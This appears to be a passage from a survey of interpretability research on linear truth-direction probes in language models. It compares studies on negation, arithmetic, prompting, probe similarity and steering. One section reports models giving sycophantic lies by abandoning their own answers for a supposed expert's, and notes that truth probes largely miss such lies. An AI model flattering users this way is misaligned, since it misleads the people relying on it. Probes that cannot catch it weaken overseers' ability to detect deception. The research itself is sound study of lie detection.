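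The model is also less likely to be able to evaluate harder statements at all. An 8-billion-parameter model may be unable to work out whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) is 13 without writing out any steps. If so, the activation contains no truth value for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues leave the link between these representations and model performance to future work. Their harder statements are also longer, so they differ from the easier ones in more than the number of steps.

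Vicidomini has some evidence that missing knowledge alone can have this effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single direction scored 0.938 on common facts that the model could reproduce, but 0.792 on more obscure facts, of which the model could complete only 32 per cent. Neither set requires arithmetic. The sample of common facts is small (45 pairs), but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

A number comparison takes one operation, so it belongs with the one-operation equations and is, if anything, easier than most of them. The limits that Poulis and colleagues found for long lists and nested sums shouldn't apply to two-digit comparisons.

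### Early layers get negated facts backwards

At layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on single facts is nearly perfect on new facts but fails on their negations. Between layers 4 and 10, such probes score close to 0 on negated facts, which means they rank almost every false statement above almost every true one. By the middle layers, they get negated facts right.

Poulis and colleagues fitted the two directions that Bürger and colleagues proposed, one that tracks truth whether or not a statement contains "not" and one whose relation to truth reverses when it does. They then measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains.

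| Layer | Reversing direction | General truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 0.38 | About 0.09 |
| 12 | About 0.33 | About 0.33 |
| 16 | Declining | The larger of the two |

In the rectangle model used earlier for comparisons, the rectangle changes across layers from tall and thin to square to wide and flat. Bürger and colleagues happened to analyze layer 12 in a closely related model, which is why the two directions looked equally important to them. Poulis and colleagues regard the two-dimensional picture as a stage the model passes through, not a general property of truth directions.

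This matters a lot for comparisons because most published results come from one layer per model. Marks and Tegmark's larger-than probes classified almost all smaller-than statements backwards in LLaMA-2-13B and were close to chance in LLaMA-2-70B. If the representation of "smaller" develops across layers the way that of "not" does, these results could reflect different stages of the same process. A probe trained the same way might then work a few layers later in LLaMA-2-13B. Nobody seems to have published layer-by-layer probe accuracy for comparisons.

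The layer where the reversal ends probably varies between models. Vicidomini found that the reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B was still present at layer 14, about halfway through the model, so choosing a middle layer does not reliably avoid it.

The truth of comparisons may not develop as late as the truth of equations. In LLaMA-3-8B, Bürger and colleagues' classifier, trained on facts, labeled nearly all comparisons correctly. If that result comes from layer 12, like most of theirs, then the truth of comparisons was readable along the general direction while the model was still processing negation. Comparisons would then be closer to recalled facts in timing, even though the model has to compute them. This is only a hint, because it combines two studies that used different versions of the model.

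### Telling the model to judge

These results also depend on the prompt. Without one, probes trained on equations transferred only weakly to single, negated and joined facts. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, such probes classified these facts almost perfectly, though they still failed on counts over cities.

This effect seems to come from the request for a verdict. A nonsense sentence of the same length, "Green table running bright", also moved the truth directions, but by less, and it didn't improve transfer. An instruction to read the sentence didn't improve transfer either. Leaving out the final "Answer" gave directions much like those from bare statements, so the question alone wasn't enough.

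One interpretation is that prompting a model for a verdict makes it represent recalled and computed truths in a common format. Another is that the probe may just be detecting the upcoming "yes" or "no". A direction for that answer would also transfer between equations and facts, so the transfer wouldn't show that the model represents both kinds of truth in the same way without the prompt. The prompt's benefit also depends on the model family. In Gemma, it mainly helped probes trained on counts to classify simple facts, and helped probes trained on equations less.

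### Five types of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Zhuofan Josh Ying and colleagues, varies the type of truth instead of the number of steps. The five types are truth by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logical truth, truth within a work of fiction, and ethical judgments. Each set except ethics has about 1,200 statements, which a language model wrote and the researchers filtered by hand.

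In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes scored above 0.95 on the type they were trained on and transferred well among all five types. This transfer may not be strong evidence against a sharp distinction between recall and computation. Logic is supposed to require computation, but many of the logical statements are textbook rules that a model may remember, such as the rule that if a = b and b = c, then a = c. The examples include one number comparison, "99 < 100", paired with the false "99 < 90", but there is no separate score for comparisons.

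The same probes scored close to chance on sycophantic lies, at about 0.55. To collect these lies, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who favored a particular answer. They counted an answer as a lie when the model dropped its original answer for the expert's. Probes also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that the user expected false statements.

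But a probe trained on all the domains, including lies, did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that directions of different generality coexist, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of them. To separate these directions, they trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this. The first direction was 85 to 100 per cent accurate, depending on the domain. After removing the shared directions, they still found others that were accurate in one domain and near chance in the rest.

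Nobody has applied this procedure to number comparisons, though it suits them well. A probe trained on both comparison sets might rely on general truth, on a number-specific feature that tracks whether the relation word fits the order of the numbers, or on both. Removing everything that comparisons share with factual statements and then probing the comparisons again would show whether a number-specific feature remains.

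### Directions that look different but agree

Researchers often compare two truth directions by the cosine of the angle between them. Ying and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure, because activations vary a lot along a few directions and barely vary along thousands of others. Two probes can therefore have very different weights along those thousands of directions and still classify every statement the same way.

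Their alternative weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, and test data with covariance matrix Σ (a table of how the entries vary together), the similarity is

(w_A · Σ w_B) / √((w_A · Σ w_A)(w_B · Σ w_B))

In an invented example, two entries vary independently, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1, and the probes' weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes seem to point in nearly opposite directions. The weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the entry whose weights have opposite signs varies much less than the other.

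Across pairs of domains, the weighted similarity accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer scores (R² = 0.98), against 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. The 98 per cent figure is less surprising than it sounds, because the weighted similarity is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe classifies those data almost perfectly, another whose scores correlate strongly with it will also do well. Computing the similarity also requires a probe trained on the new domain, so it can't predict transfer to a domain without labels.

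The criticism of the ordinary cosine still holds, and it weakens some evidence for separate truth directions. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that directions for correct answers on three question sets are nearly perpendicular in five models, with no cosine above 0.31. Given the example above, those angles are weak evidence of whether the directions would classify the same answers alike. The same is true of the angles between larger-than and smaller-than directions, so transfer scores are the better guide in both cases.

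### Why specific directions steer better

To test whether these directions affect answers, Ying and colleagues added them to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

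These effects are small. A change of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by about 1.05. The specific directions worked mostly by making the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely but raised the wrong one more. Both effects were largest where the model already strongly favored the right answer, so the edits mostly changed its confidence.

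The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that the questions test factual knowledge, which is also what many of the specific directions came from, whereas the general direction includes variation from sycophantic lies. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The second is that only the specific directions affect the output, and the general one is just a combination of them that a probe can construct. The first explanation seems sufficient for effects of this size.

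It is also consistent with the earlier result from LLaMA-2-70B, where a direction learned from comparisons almost completely reversed the model's verdicts on translations. LLaMA-2-70B was judging whether a statement was true, while Ying's model was recalling an answer. A direction shared between numbers and translations could well matter for judging truth but not for recalling an answer.

### "Not", "and", "or" and answers to questions

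Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, propose that consistency depends on the model's capability. They trained probes on affirmative facts from six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. As a control, the researchers scrambled the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, and scores on one topic fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the truth direction the probes found depended on what the model had learned.

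Success means any score above 0.5, which is a low bar. Bao and colleagues also used only one layer per model, choosing the layer where true and false statements were farthest apart. For Llama-2-13B this was layer 13, but Marks and Tegmark found that the directions for cities and their negations don't line up in that model until layer 15. Some of the apparent lack of capability may therefore come from measuring slightly too early in the network.

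Probes trained on single statements, both affirmative and negated, also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B, though on three of the topics they did better with "and" than with "or". This doesn't establish that the model computes the truth of the whole statement, because a probe could succeed by adding up the truth of the parts. A true "and" statement has two true parts and a false one has at most one, while a true "or" statement has at least one true part and a false one has none. In both cases, the sum is higher for true statements than for false ones. The weaker results with "or" do suggest that the activation contains more than a plain sum.

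The probes also transferred to question answering, including multiple-choice exam questions and trivia. Putting examples with wrong answers earlier in the prompt made little difference, so the probes seem to respond to the final answer. On trivia, 55.3 per cent of the model's sampled answers were right. The probe accepted 80.3 per cent of the answers, and 64.1 per cent of those were right. It was therefore a weak filter, keeping 93 per cent of the right answers but also almost two thirds of the wrong ones.

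### Where the studies disagree

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) report the least encouraging results in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. The probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but not between those sets and arithmetic problems.

| Study | What the probe judges | Layers | Transfer |
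|---|---|---|---|
| Poulis and colleagues | Statements about cities, and equations | All | Good among simple facts, poor to long counts and multi-step equations |
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | Five types of statement, and the model's lies | One, chosen for transfer among the five types | Good among the types, near chance on sycophantic lies |
| Bao and colleagues | Statements, and answers to questions | One per model, chosen for separation | Uneven to "not", better to "and" and "or" |
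| Azizian and colleagues | The model's own answers | The last, and one three quarters of the way up | Good among general-knowledge questions, poor elsewhere |

Azizian et al.'s arithmetic result is weak evidence for a distinction between recall and computation, because their probes for biology questions were isolated too, and much of biology is recall. They also found that activations cluster by task before they divide into right and wrong, which could hurt transfer between any two unlike sets of questions.

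Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a jointly trained probe shows. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did nearly as well as probes trained on single tasks, which resembles Ying's result. But it did no better than a probe made by adding up the weights of seven separate probes, and they take this to mean that it combined unrelated directions. A harder test is to leave the target task out of training. Azizian's probes did badly on that test, while Ying's passed an even stricter version across five types of truth, with only one type in training. A probe on LLaMA-3-8B also passed when tested on number comparisons, though its training data contained no comparisons.

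The choice of layer explains the reversal on negated facts, and perhaps the one on smaller-than statements. It doesn't explain the failure on long counts, since Poulis and colleagues searched every layer. Among plain statements, the type of truth matters little. Lies depend on a different factor, what the user wants to hear. In Llama-70B, probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before the model was trained as a chatbot and 0.62 afterward.

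Difficulty is the best remaining explanation for the failures on counting and multi-step arithmetic, but it could mean either that the model can't do the task or that it stores the result in another form. Testing the probes separately on statements the model classifies correctly would help distinguish these possibilities. If fact-trained probes worked on the counts that the model gets right, the limit would be the model's ability to count. If they failed even there, the model would have to be storing computed truths in a form that probes for recalled truths don't detect.
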